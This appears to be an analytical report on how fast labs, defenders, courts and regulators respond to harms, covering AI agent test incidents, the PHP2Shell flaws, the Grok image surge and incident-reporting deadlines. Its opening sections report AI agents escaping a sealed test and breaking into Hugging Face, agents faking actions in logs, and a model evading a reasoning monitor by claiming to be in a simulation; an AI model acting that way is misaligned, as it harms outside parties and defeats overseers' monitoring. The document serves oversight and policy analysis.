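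How well the rule works depends largely on what staff count as a false alert. The June alert was real, since agents were doing what the monitoring tool had detected. But staff could explain the activity, and people can easily mistake an explanation for grounds to dismiss an alert. For the rule to work, staff can't accept "it's only the test" as a reason for dismissal. OpenAI also describes the rule as part of its monitoring of models' reasoning and actions, whereas the alerts of 27 June and 19 July came from a cybersecurity tool. The company is writing further rules that would cover security alerts and make clear who may pause or end a test.

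Anthropic's software flagged faulty training tasks, such as ones that a model could pass by cheating, but human reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed the flags. Those tasks then stayed in use longer. Anthropic is now making flags harder to dismiss.

False alerts could also weaken the new rule. Suppose a laboratory runs 100,000 tests a day and its software wrongly flags one in 10,000. Staff would have ten false alerts to clear each day, which would take at most five hours. If the software wrongly flagged one in 1,000, they would have 100 false alerts and up to 50 hours of work every day. They would have to pause many harmless tests or start clearing alerts by habit, as users do with permission requests.

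Pausing a test causes little disruption, because no customer is waiting for the result and the company can usually run the test again. Stopping by default therefore suits a laboratory much better than a hospital or a battlefield.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents had been back on the internet for three days by then. But OpenAI expanded the monitoring in response to this incident, so detecting the same incident is an easy test of it. A page also helps only if someone acts on it, and the staff who received the June alert, two weeks before the break-in, let the test continue.

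Monitoring may also sometimes fail. Anthropic tested several monitors on its own incidents. One kind, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the model that published the harmful package, because the model had kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated that claim as true.

Agents may also alter the records a monitor reads. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it analysed contained faked actions, all of them small experiments and easy to spot. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors read. These two statements are hard to reconcile, and nobody outside OpenAI has checked whether the new monitoring could be fooled in this way.

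When Anthropic's new safeguard software detects that a model is trying to escape from a test or has unexpectedly reached the internet, it blocks the action, ends the test and then alerts someone. This removes the half hour in which staff decide what to do. Anthropic reports that this kind of live blocking reliably catches the behaviour seen in its incidents, though that too is a test with hindsight. The software still has to recognise the problem, and it will sometimes end a harmless test.

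The two approaches suit different alerts. Software can end a test at once if a model reaches the internet from a test that is supposed to be sealed, because no human judgment is needed. When a model has permission to use the internet, a person may need to judge odd behavior there, and half an hour followed by a pause is a reasonable limit. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers a page. Until that is ready, its rule depends on someone answering.

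## Cyberattacks and the time to patch

Most organisations under attack cannot control the attacker, as a laboratory can by switching off its own agents, so their main protection is to fix software flaws before anyone uses them in an attack. They usually assume they will have days or weeks to do this. The October 2026 emergency over two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, is a good test of that assumption.

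### From discovery to repair

Defenders have to find a flaw and report it to the people who maintain the software. The maintainers then write and publish a fix, which everyone who runs the software has to install. Attackers have to learn of the flaw, work out how to use it, and find computers that still have it. Publishing a fix also helps attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was.

Researchers therefore usually keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready, a practice called coordinated disclosure. The secrecy gains time only if nobody else finds the flaw or leaks it.

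The decision window for installing a fix opens when the fix is published and closes when the first attack reaches a given computer. Suppose a company installs updates every Sunday and a fix comes out on a Monday. If attackers need two weeks to prepare, the company finishes with a week to spare. If they need three days, its computers are open to attack from Thursday to Sunday, even if its staff install the fix on schedule.

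### Two flaws in PHP

The two PHP flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let a stranger run commands on a web server without logging in. The early part of this timeline comes from The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The time of the release comes from EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026), which cites the EU's cybersecurity agency.

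| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer finds the first signs of the problem. Work on a fix stalls. |
| 11 August 2026 | The security firm Calif and OpenAI separately report that attackers could use it to run code on servers. |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempted attack. |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' identification numbers start circulating online. |
| 20 October, 21:57 | A decoy server receives a request that looks like an attack. |
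| 21 October, 13:40 | PHP releases the fixes. |
| 23–24 October | Attackers break into most of a group of 24 firewalls, according to the security company Dream. |
| 26 October | Researchers have confirmed successful attacks on decoy servers. The US cybersecurity agency CISA orders civilian agencies to patch by 29 October. |
| 19 November | PHP fixes seven more critical flaws, including one that the October release had not fully repaired. |

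By far the longest delay came before anyone treated the problem as urgent. In 2024 nobody knew a practical way to exploit it, and every proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's software. The security team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree on which drawbacks to accept. The PHP Foundation calls the delay a "structural failure" and says the team is moving towards majority decisions.

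Giving the problem a low priority was reasonable while exploiting it seemed impractical, but AI made that judgment outdated. The researchers who reported the flaws in 2026 had used OpenAI and Google models in their audits, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). Maintainers can no longer assume that old, theoretical flaws will remain impractical to exploit.

After the August reports, the team took 71 days to release the fixes. The flaws were in parts of PHP that handle nearly every request, so a careless repair could have broken many websites. Whittaker (2026) says in *PHP had a rough week for security* that big web hosts received the fixes before the public did. Those hosts could protect many websites while the flaws were still secret.

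The team also had many other reports to handle. Between July and mid-October, it published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and paid developers, one of whom must read each report and try to reproduce it before the team gives a verdict. AI helps the team sort reports, but the team has more to read because outsiders also use AI to write them.

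The leak came two days before the planned release, and PHP brought the release forward, publishing the fixes less than 23 hours after the leak. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) describes the suspicious request that reached one of the security company's decoys seven hours after the leak. But at least one attacker seems to have known about the flaws earlier. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) reports that the attempt Amazon recorded on 17 October came three days before the leak.

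Thousands of separate organisations then had to install the fixes. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that people running servers spent the day working out whether they used PHP at all, where to get the update and whether it had installed properly. A company could have answered the first question months earlier by keeping an up-to-date list of its software.

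### Precautions and the missing catastrophe

Kelly (2026) reports in *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* that security agencies told organisations to patch immediately or take their systems offline. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Irei (2026) asks in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry overreacted.

The mass attack many people feared had not happened by 26 October. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that one laboratory's sensors had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. Most of these addresses had only been used to probe for weak servers. A researcher at the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successful attacks on decoys, but had deliberately made them easy targets.

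Early reports of damage were also unreliable. On 23 October, Palo Alto Networks linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell, but withdrew the claim two days later. Sophos, another security company, also retracted a report of a successful attack. Anyone deciding that week whether to keep a website offline did not know whether the attacks worked.

Later findings were worse than what was known on 26 October. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) says that Dream found 24 compromised firewalls. The attackers had found about 19,000 such firewalls online and narrowed the list to 240 targets. On 22 of the 24, they only left themselves a way back in. They went further on the other two, which seemed to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Dream sells security services, and CISA declined to comment on its report.

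If Dream is right, most of these break-ins had already happened when researchers said they knew of no victims. Discovering a break-in can take longer than carrying one out, so the absence of reports after five days is only weak evidence of safety. Installing the fix after a break-in also wouldn't remove the attackers' way back in.

Even so, two dozen firewalls are very few compared with the millions of websites people had worried about. Whittaker, who had expected a wave of attacks, thinks the secrecy largely held and the flaws were difficult to exploit. Both explanations are plausible. The effect of the website restrictions is much harder to judge, because nobody knows which of those sites attackers would have broken into.

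Briefly limiting access still looks sensible for a site like the BBC's. Its readers lose some news for a few hours, and the site can reopen once staff install the fix. The advice was much less suitable for organisations whose websites people need urgently, such as a hospital that takes emergency referrals online. Warnings that always sound equally alarming may also become easier to ignore.

A fast response also depends on having a fix to install. *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reports that someone published a further critical PHP flaw two days after the October release. PHP planned to release its fix on 19 November, 27 days later. During those weeks, companies could restrict access or watch for attacks, but they had no official update to install, however quickly their staff worked.

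*PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the November release also corrected an incomplete October fix, so even a company that had updated within minutes in October needed to update again.

### How long attackers need

Mandiant, a Google business that sells help dealing with cyberattacks, estimates the average time between the release of a fix for a software flaw and the first known attack using that flaw. The estimate fell from 63 days for 2018–19 to five days for 2023 and minus seven days for 2025, meaning that in 2025 the first known attack came, on average, a week before the fix was released.

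Patching is still worthwhile when the average time to exploit is negative. Suppose attackers exploit four flaws ten days after the fix and a fifth flaw 75 days before it. The average is minus seven days, yet a company that patches within a week of each fix avoids four of the five attacks. The estimates also leave out flaws that nobody attacks. VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, offers a more useful figure. Of the flaws it added to its list of exploited ones in 2025, attackers had used about 29% on or before the day the flaw became public, which left defenders at least some time to deal with the rest.

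Official deadlines have tended to allow more time. A 2021 CISA order gave US civilian agencies two weeks to fix most newly listed flaws, although CISA could shorten that. Britain's Cyber Essentials certification scheme gives organisations 14 days to install fixes for serious flaws. *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (Greig, 2026) reports that CISA allowed three days for PHP2Shell.

But the three days began on 26 October, when CISA added the flaws to its catalogue of exploited ones. The deadline therefore fell eight days after the fixes came out, and five days after the later of the two dates on which Dream says most of the firewall attacks took place. CISA had urged everyone to patch immediately on 21 October, but it had not yet observed any attacks, according to gHale's *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now* (2026). A deadline that starts with evidence of attacks can protect later victims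 but comes too late for the first ones. For a flaw in software as common as PHP, counting from the release of the fix would make more sense.

It isn't practical to treat every flaw this way. Researchers had recorded more than 100,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, or more than 300 a day. The count was over twice the total for 2025, and VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. But the share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, according to the French technology site Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026).

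This is good evidence against the idea that every flaw AI finds soon becomes an attack. Most are too minor, too rare or too difficult to be worth an attacker's time. But if the share stays at 1.4% while the total grows from under 50,000 to 100,000, defenders have 1,400 dangerous flaws to deal with instead of under 700. The share for 2026 could also rise later, as attackers begin to exploit flaws from the autumn.

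The 1,400 flaws exploited over ten and a half months average only four or five a day, and no company uses all of the affected software. But it is hard to tell which flaws matter before an attack happens. A company can reasonably install most updates weekly if it can install the urgent ones within hours. Small organisations may struggle to patch that quickly. Alspach (2026) notes in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* that the speed of the response to PHP2Shell could vary a lot with an organisation's size.

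### After the break-in

Once attackers are inside a network, it is too late to patch, and defenders have to stop them before they spread from the first computer to others. The security company CrowdStrike reported that criminal groups took an average of 29 minutes to spread in 2025, down from 48 minutes the year before. The fastest took 27 seconds. These figures come from intrusions that CrowdStrike observed, so they may not be typical, and the company benefits if customers think they need faster protection. But even if the true average were two hours, a team that reads its alerts the next morning would be too late to stop the spread.

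AI agents can do much of this work. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which a group that it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. The group broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation.

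At its busiest, the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this the next day.) Two requests per second is 7,200 an hour, too many for an analyst to follow one by one.

Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September and spent ten days working out how far the campaign extended. It banned accounts as it identified them, so the attackers didn't have uninterrupted access for all ten days. But the investigation would have been far too slow as the only defence for a company whose network they had already entered. The victims needed defences that worked the same day, as did Hugging Face, where agents had administrator access within 13 hours.

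The attackers also faced human delays because they reviewed the AI's work before moving to more sensitive stages. Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or invented passwords that didn't work. Some outside researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for anyone to check its account. The 80–90% figure is therefore Anthropic's estimate of how its own product behaved, and doesn't mean that AI could have run the campaign alone.

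AI has improved a lot since then. Dream found signs of several AI tools in the attack on the firewalls, including Claude Code and the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi, but these signs don't show how much of the work the tools did.

Attackers can hand work to unreliable software sooner than defenders can, because they can tolerate mistakes that defenders can't. If an attacker's AI agent tries a made-up password, the attempt fails and the agent tries something else, but when a defender's program wrongly disconnects a payment system, the defender's own company loses sales.

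### What software can do without waiting

An automatic stop makes most sense when it causes little disruption and is easy to reverse. Security software can disconnect one laptop from the network, lock one account or block one internet address within seconds, and staff can undo any of these in minutes.

Suppose only one alarm in 20 is real. If each false alarm keeps an employee from working for an hour, at a cost of $50, the company loses $950 for every real attack the software stops, which is a bargain. If each false alarm instead shuts an online shop for an hour, and the shop earns $100,000 an hour, the company loses $1.9 million for every real attack. It would need much more reliable alarms, or a gentler response, before letting the software shut the shop without human approval.

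Automatic patching fixes flaws sooner but can break older software. Phones and web browsers already install many updates automatically, and the owner of a small blog would probably be safer if PHP did too. A bank, however, may have old programs that stop working after an update. It can keep the previous version and switch back, but this restores the flaw. The bank can avoid choosing between a broken website and a vulnerable one by first testing the update on a copy of its systems, but this takes longer.

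A CrowdStrike update in July 2024 shows what can go wrong when a trusted program changes millions of computers at once. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, the company sent its security software on Windows computers a file meant to help it recognise new kinds of attack, but a mistake in the file made the computers crash. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million were affected. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments.

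CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, the update had crashed an average of more than 100,000 computers a minute. The quick withdrawal prevented further damage but did little for the computers that had already crashed, because many couldn't stay on long enough to download a correction. Staff had to repair them by hand, often one at a time. CrowdStrike said about 99% of its Windows software was running again by 29 July, ten days after the update.

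A fault in CrowdStrike's testing software had let the faulty file pass. CrowdStrike released new versions of its main program in stages, but it sent files of this kind to all its customers at once. If it had first sent the file to 1% of the affected computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike later began releasing these files in stages and gave customers more control over when they receive them.

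For most updates, a brief automatic trial on a small group of computers is worth an hour's delay. An attacker who spreads in 29 minutes could use that hour, but most customers won't face a brand-new attack in any given hour, and a faulty update sent to everyone would reach all of them. An hour is also short compared with the days companies usually take to install a fix. The maker can program the release to halt if the trial computers stop responding, so nobody has to notice the crash first.

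Automatic isolation can be just as selective. A hospital could let its security software disconnect a scanner from the internet but not switch it off, so that doctors can keep examining patients while staff check the alarm. The hospital would need to test this first, because some scanners may depend on an outside service.

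## Court orders and the Grok image abuse of 2026

A hospital can disconnect its own scanner within seconds, but people harmed by another company's software have to ask that company to stop and, if it refuses, ask a court to make it. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot from X's owner xAI, to undress people in photos. Researchers estimate that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. A Dutch court ordered X and Grok to stop 87 days after the feature's launch. *Dutch court orders X, Grok to stop AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Jahangir, 2026) calls this the first binding European injunction of its kind.

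### How quickly a judge can act

An injunction is a court order to do something or, more often, to stop doing it. A company that disobeys risks fines or other penalties. Judges can grant a temporary injunction before a trial if too much harm would happen in the meantime. Because they haven't yet heard all the evidence, the applicant has to pass a demanding test. US federal judges weigh four things, which the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) lists in a later case about Grok:

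- how likely the applicant is to win the case
- whether the applicant faces irreparable harm, usually meaning harm that money can't make good later
- how that harm compares with the harm an injunction would do to others
- the public interest

The quickest kind of court order is an emergency order, which US courts call a temporary restraining order. It lasts only until the judge can hold a fuller hearing. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Four days later a judge ordered the company to keep his account locked until 6 May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI had already suspended the account the day before she sued.

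A preliminary injunction usually takes weeks to obtain, because both sides submit evidence and argue at a hearing. Once granted, it can stay in force until the final judgment, which may take years. Offlimits, a centre of expertise on online abuse, brought the Dutch case. In its *Summons in Summary Proceedings* (2026), it told the judge that an earlier case of this type had taken more than two years, even though that case sought only an injunction.

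A court order binds people and companies, so someone at the company still has to change the software. xAI runs Grok on its own servers, so it could at least switch off image editing. If people had downloaded the model, a court would have had to order each user separately to stop. After the July 2026 break-in, a court order would not have helped OpenAI find its missed copy any sooner. If nobody controls an AI agent, there is no one for a court to order to stop it.

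### Three million images in eleven days

Musk announced the editing feature around 29 December 2025. Two days later he posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and requests rose sharply. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

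The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the about 4.6 million images Grok made in the 11 days that ended on 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results. The CCDH classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised, which implies a total of just over 3 million, or 273,000 a day and 190 a minute. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which gives an estimated total of about 23,000. Because the sample contained so few of these images, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

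Conger and her colleagues at the New York Times made a more cautious estimate of 1.8 million images, or 200,000 a day, which covered only images of women. The CCDH's estimate of 3 million included men and children and counted underwear and swimwear as sexualised, so it covers much more than nudity. Neither estimate shows how many of the people pictured had consented.

The timeline below compares the CCDH's rate of 273,000 sexualised images a day with the legal response. Most of the dates come from the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026). *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) gives the dates for Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator. The last column assumes a constant rate from the start of 29 December. Its figures after 8 January are hypothetical, because X then restricted the feature and output fell sharply.

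| Date | What happened | Images by then at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December | X launches image editing with Grok. | 0 |
| 4 January | xAI strengthens its safeguards for images of children, according to its lawyers. | 1.6 million |
| 5 January | Ofcom contacts X and sets a deadline of 9 January. | 1.9 million |
| 8–9 January | X limits image generation to paying users. | 3.0 million |
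| 10–11 January | Indonesia and then Malaysia block Grok. | 3.3 million |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation. | 3.8 million |
| 14 January | X announces technical measures against undressing real people. | 4.4 million |
| 16 January | California's attorney general sends xAI a cease-and-desist letter. | 4.9 million |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation. | 7.6 million |
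| 4 February | Offlimits sends a warning letter. | 10.1 million |
| 19 February | Offlimits applies to the court. | 14.2 million |
| 26 March | The Amsterdam court orders a halt. | 23.7 million |

The real total by 26 March was almost certainly far below 23.7 million. The constant rate also overstates the first two days, before Musk's post.

Even an unusually quick court order would have come after most of the surge. If a victim had sued on New Year's Day and got an order in four days, as the woman in the ChatGPT case did, Grok would already have made 1.9 million images at its average rate. The order could have prevented at most 1.1 million more by 8 January. The victim would also have had only three days, over a holiday, to gather evidence and find a lawyer.

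xAI was in a much better position. Nobody could have reviewed 190 images a minute, but nobody needed to, because Grok was posting them in public and the company could have switched the feature off. At xAI this was an organisational failure rather than a problem of machine speed. For a court that needs five weeks, though, an 11-day surge is too fast.

### What made X restrict the feature

After X's first restriction, paying users could still have Grok undress people (Futurism, 2026). But far fewer people could use the feature, so the number of images dropped.

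The technical measures seem to have done more to reduce the content. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that around half the images in its sample from late December and 1 January showed people in minimal clothing. By 13–14 January the share had fallen below 10%. Grok's app and website still produced much more explicit images than its account on X did.

No court had ordered any of this. The Amsterdam judge wrote that the companies acted after a public outcry, but Ofcom's deadline fell in the same week as the first restriction, and two countries had blocked Grok by the time X announced the second. We can't tell which of these mattered most. X also had a commercial reason to wait. On 6 January its head of product said engagement was the highest in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

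### The Amsterdam order

Jahangir reports that Offlimits sued because it thought regulators were moving too slowly. Offlimits first sent its letter by post and email, and also to lawyers who usually represented X in the Netherlands. One of them replied that he wasn't acting in this case and that X wanted letters sent directly by post. Offlimits heard nothing of substance from the companies until 6 March, more than four weeks after the letter, when their lawyers categorically denied that Grok still allowed such images.

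Three days later, Offlimits used Grok to make a video of a real man undressing. The video persuaded the judge there was reasonable doubt about the new safeguards. The companies replied that Grok's feature on X had refused the same prompts when they tried them. They admitted that they hadn't tested prompts that stated a minor's age, because such prompts were prohibited. This made it hard for them to claim that nobody could use Grok to make sexual images of children.

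Offlimits therefore only had to raise a reasonable doubt about the safeguards, not prove how often they failed. The companies then had to show that the safeguards worked, and they couldn't. OpenAI later adopted a similar approach for its tests, stopping them by default. The judge added that the companies would never have to pay a penalty if Grok really couldn't make the images, as they insisted.

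The penalty is €100,000 a day for each of three companies, up to €10 million each. A company that ignored the order would reach its limit after 100 days and owe nothing more, although Offlimits could then go back to court.

Offlimits got its order in 35 days partly because it asked for little. It didn't seek damages or the removal of existing images, and it explained in the summons that it had limited its claims so that the judge could easily grant them. The order could therefore prevent new images but did not address the millions from January.

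The ban on undressing covers people who live in the Netherlands. Offlimits (2026) argues that it applies worldwide in practice, because Grok doesn't check where the person in a photo lives. This argument holds as long as Grok has no such check. But the judge declined to rule on whether X's American company could distribute images of fictional children outside the Netherlands.

### The case for slow law

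A law can change behaviour before anyone goes to court, which is one good reason for lawyers not to judge the legal system only by how fast it can stop something. In May 2026 Minnesota legislators voted 197 to 1 to ban companies from letting users make realistic fake nudes of identifiable people. The ban took effect on 1 August, and xAI warned that penalties could reach $500,000 per violation. *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that, by the time a judge ruled in September on xAI's request to block the law, the company said it had already disabled the capability for users in the state.

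Deterrence failed in the Netherlands, where making and sharing fake nudes without consent was already illegal in December 2025. Minnesota's law may have worked better because it clearly targets the companies that supply the tools. In Amsterdam, xAI had argued that users make the images and Grok is only their tool. The company also faced several lawsuits by August, so the new law may not have been its only reason to change Grok.

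Courts can also award compensation afterwards. Five children have brought a class action against xAI, and two families in Arkansas and a British member of parliament have sued it too. According to the Minnesota memorandum, SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from these and other claims. The prospect of such losses is a far stronger incentive than the Dutch penalties.

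But compensation is slow and incomplete. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI on 15 January over sexual images of her, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026) reports that nearly six months later, the parties in what appears to be the same case were still arguing about which court should hear it. Many victims have nobody to sue, because more than half don't know who made the images. Money also doesn't remove the images. One woman told Minnesota legislators that fake images of her would be online "for forever".

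The strongest argument for acting slowly is that a quick decision may be wrong. xAI says Minnesota's law restricts free speech and could cover some images that people have agreed to. On 29 July, it asked a federal court for an emergency order to block the law. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) denied the request two days later because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law. On 4 September, the same judge refused a preliminary injunction, writing that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

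xAI appealed, and on 2 October an appeals court put the law on hold, MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. The law had been in force for 62 days. If the courts eventually find it unconstitutional, the hold will have spared xAI from obeying an invalid law. If they uphold it, people in Minnesota will have gone without its protection while the judges decided.

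This is a good reason to take time over permanent bans and large fines, but a weaker reason to leave a photo editor running for a few weeks while a court considers the evidence. If a judge wrongly pauses the feature, xAI loses some subscriptions and users lose a form of entertainment, but if the judge wrongly lets it run, strangers may copy the images and keep them for good. US federal judges can also require an applicant to put up money to compensate the other side if the injunction turns out to be wrong. A judge should want stronger evidence before halting software that a hospital depends on.

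### Interim measures and national blocks

Some regulators can order a temporary halt before they finish investigating. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy a day later and restored it after about four weeks, once it had made changes. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission can impose interim measures on large platforms in urgent cases if there is early evidence of a violation and a risk of serious harm to users. In April 2024 the Commission threatened to suspend a TikTok Lite feature that rewarded people for watching videos, and TikTok withdrew it within two days.

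These cases suggest that a regulator can move faster than even a fast court if it is willing to act on incomplete evidence. Both companies controlled their products and chose to comply, and neither wanted a long fight over one feature or one country.

Full investigations are far slower. The Commission investigated X for two years before issuing its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million for other violations, which X is now challenging in court (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The Commission opened a case against Meta in April 2024 and published preliminary findings on scam advertisements only on 3 December 2026. Meta can now inspect the file and reply before any decision (European Commission, 2026, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*).

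Ofcom likewise has to hear a company's arguments before a provisional decision and again before a final one. It contacted X a week after the launch, but a month after opening its formal investigation it still hadn't issued a notice that X had broken the law. The early contact may have been the more useful step, since X restricted the feature by Ofcom's deadline.

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked all of Grok within two weeks of the launch. The blocks also cut off people who used it for homework or translation, and anyone who could disguise their location could get around them. Both countries lifted their blocks within a month. An order limited to image editing would have caused much less disruption, but it would have required the company's cooperation, whereas a government can block a website without the company's help.

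### Forty-eight hours to remove an image

The US Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after the person in it makes a valid request. It covers realistic AI fakes, and platforms must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. These requirements took effect on 19 May 2026, more than four months after the Grok surge, so they have a short track record.

Such a duty might have helped with images that stayed online. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still available on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. St. Clair says xAI failed to remove images of her after she asked publicly and privately.

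But the 48 hours start when someone complains, and victims may not know that the images exist. RAINN, an anti-sexual violence organisation, told Minnesota legislators about a woman who didn't learn about fake pornography of her for more than seven months. The Act also covers only nudity and sexual acts, so it would have missed many of the bikini pictures. A platform could meet every deadline while its image generator kept making new abusive images. At the January rate, Grok would have produced about 546,000 sexualised images in the 48 hours allowed for a single request.

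Civil liberties groups worry that a platform that has to decide within 48 hours may remove a lawful picture rather than risk a penalty. A mistaken removal is usually easy to reverse, however, as long as the platform keeps a copy and lets the person who posted the picture object.

Europe has since banned AI tools that undress people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *Court bans Grok from publishing deepfake nudes without consent* (2026) reports that the European Parliament approved the measure by 569 votes to 45 on the day of the Amsterdam judgment. The ban took effect in the first week of December 2026, about 11 months after the surge. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needed another rule or should have enforced those it had. The new ban could help if it leads companies to test image tools before releasing them.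 In January, Grok had made well over a million images before regulators could ask X for explanations.

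## Deadlines and stop duties in AI law

European regulators could see the Grok images because Grok posted them publicly. Many AI failures happen on a company's own computers, where outsiders can't see them, so lawmakers have begun to require companies to report serious incidents. The deadlines range from 24 hours to 15 days, generally counted from when the company finds out about the incident, not when the harm begins.

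### Four sets of deadlines

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the models inside them. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets deadlines for providers of high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring, credit scoring or running a power grid, to report serious incidents to the authorities. The deadlines for the most capable general-purpose models are in the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta hasn't, according to Gardhouse and colleagues.

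California (SB 53) and New York (the RAISE Act) each have their own law for developers of the most advanced models. The RAISE Act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

| Rule | Time limit | What starts the clock | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious incidents | The provider, or in some cases the business using the system, becomes aware of the incident | 2 August 2026, but see below |
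| EU code of practice | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm | The company becomes aware that its model was involved | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury; otherwise 15 days | The developer discovers the incident | 1 January 2026 |
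| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer learns of the incident or has good reason to believe it happened | 1 January 2027 |

The EU deadlines set the latest time a provider may report. Article 73 requires the provider to report as soon as it establishes that its system probably caused the incident. According to the law firm Freshfields, a business using the system must take over the provider's reporting duties if it can't get an answer from the provider within 24 hours.

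Amendments to the EU AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. A marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that they postponed the main rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, or until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The reporting duty in Article 73 is in a different chapter and has applied since 2 August 2026. But the article that defines which systems are high-risk is in the postponed part, so it's doubtful that anyone has to report yet.

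Lawmakers did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models, as the National Law Review points out. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

### The clocks and the July break-in

These limits may well not have applied when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The EU Act excludes most research and testing before a system goes on the market, most of SB 53's incident categories involve death, injury or catastrophic risk, and the RAISE Act wasn't yet in force.

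The agents first took confidential data on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. On 20 July, OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible, so each deadline would have started running then.

| Time limit | Last day to report | Days since the agents first took data | Days since Hugging Face cut them off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 21 July | 10 | 8 |
| 2 days | 22 July | 11 | 9 |
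| 72 hours | 23 July | 12 | 10 |
| 5 days | 25 July | 14 | 12 |
| 15 days | 4 August | 24 | 22 |

OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, within the shortest of these limits. A report required immediately on discovery would still have arrived a week after the attack ended. Shortening the limit from 15 days to one would remove two weeks of delay after discovery but would not affect the nine days before it.

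Starting the clock earlier could have made more difference. If it had started with the monitoring alert on 27 June, a 72-hour limit would have required a report by 30 June, 11 days before the agents took anything from Hugging Face. A 15-day limit would have expired on 12 July, when the agents already had administrator access.

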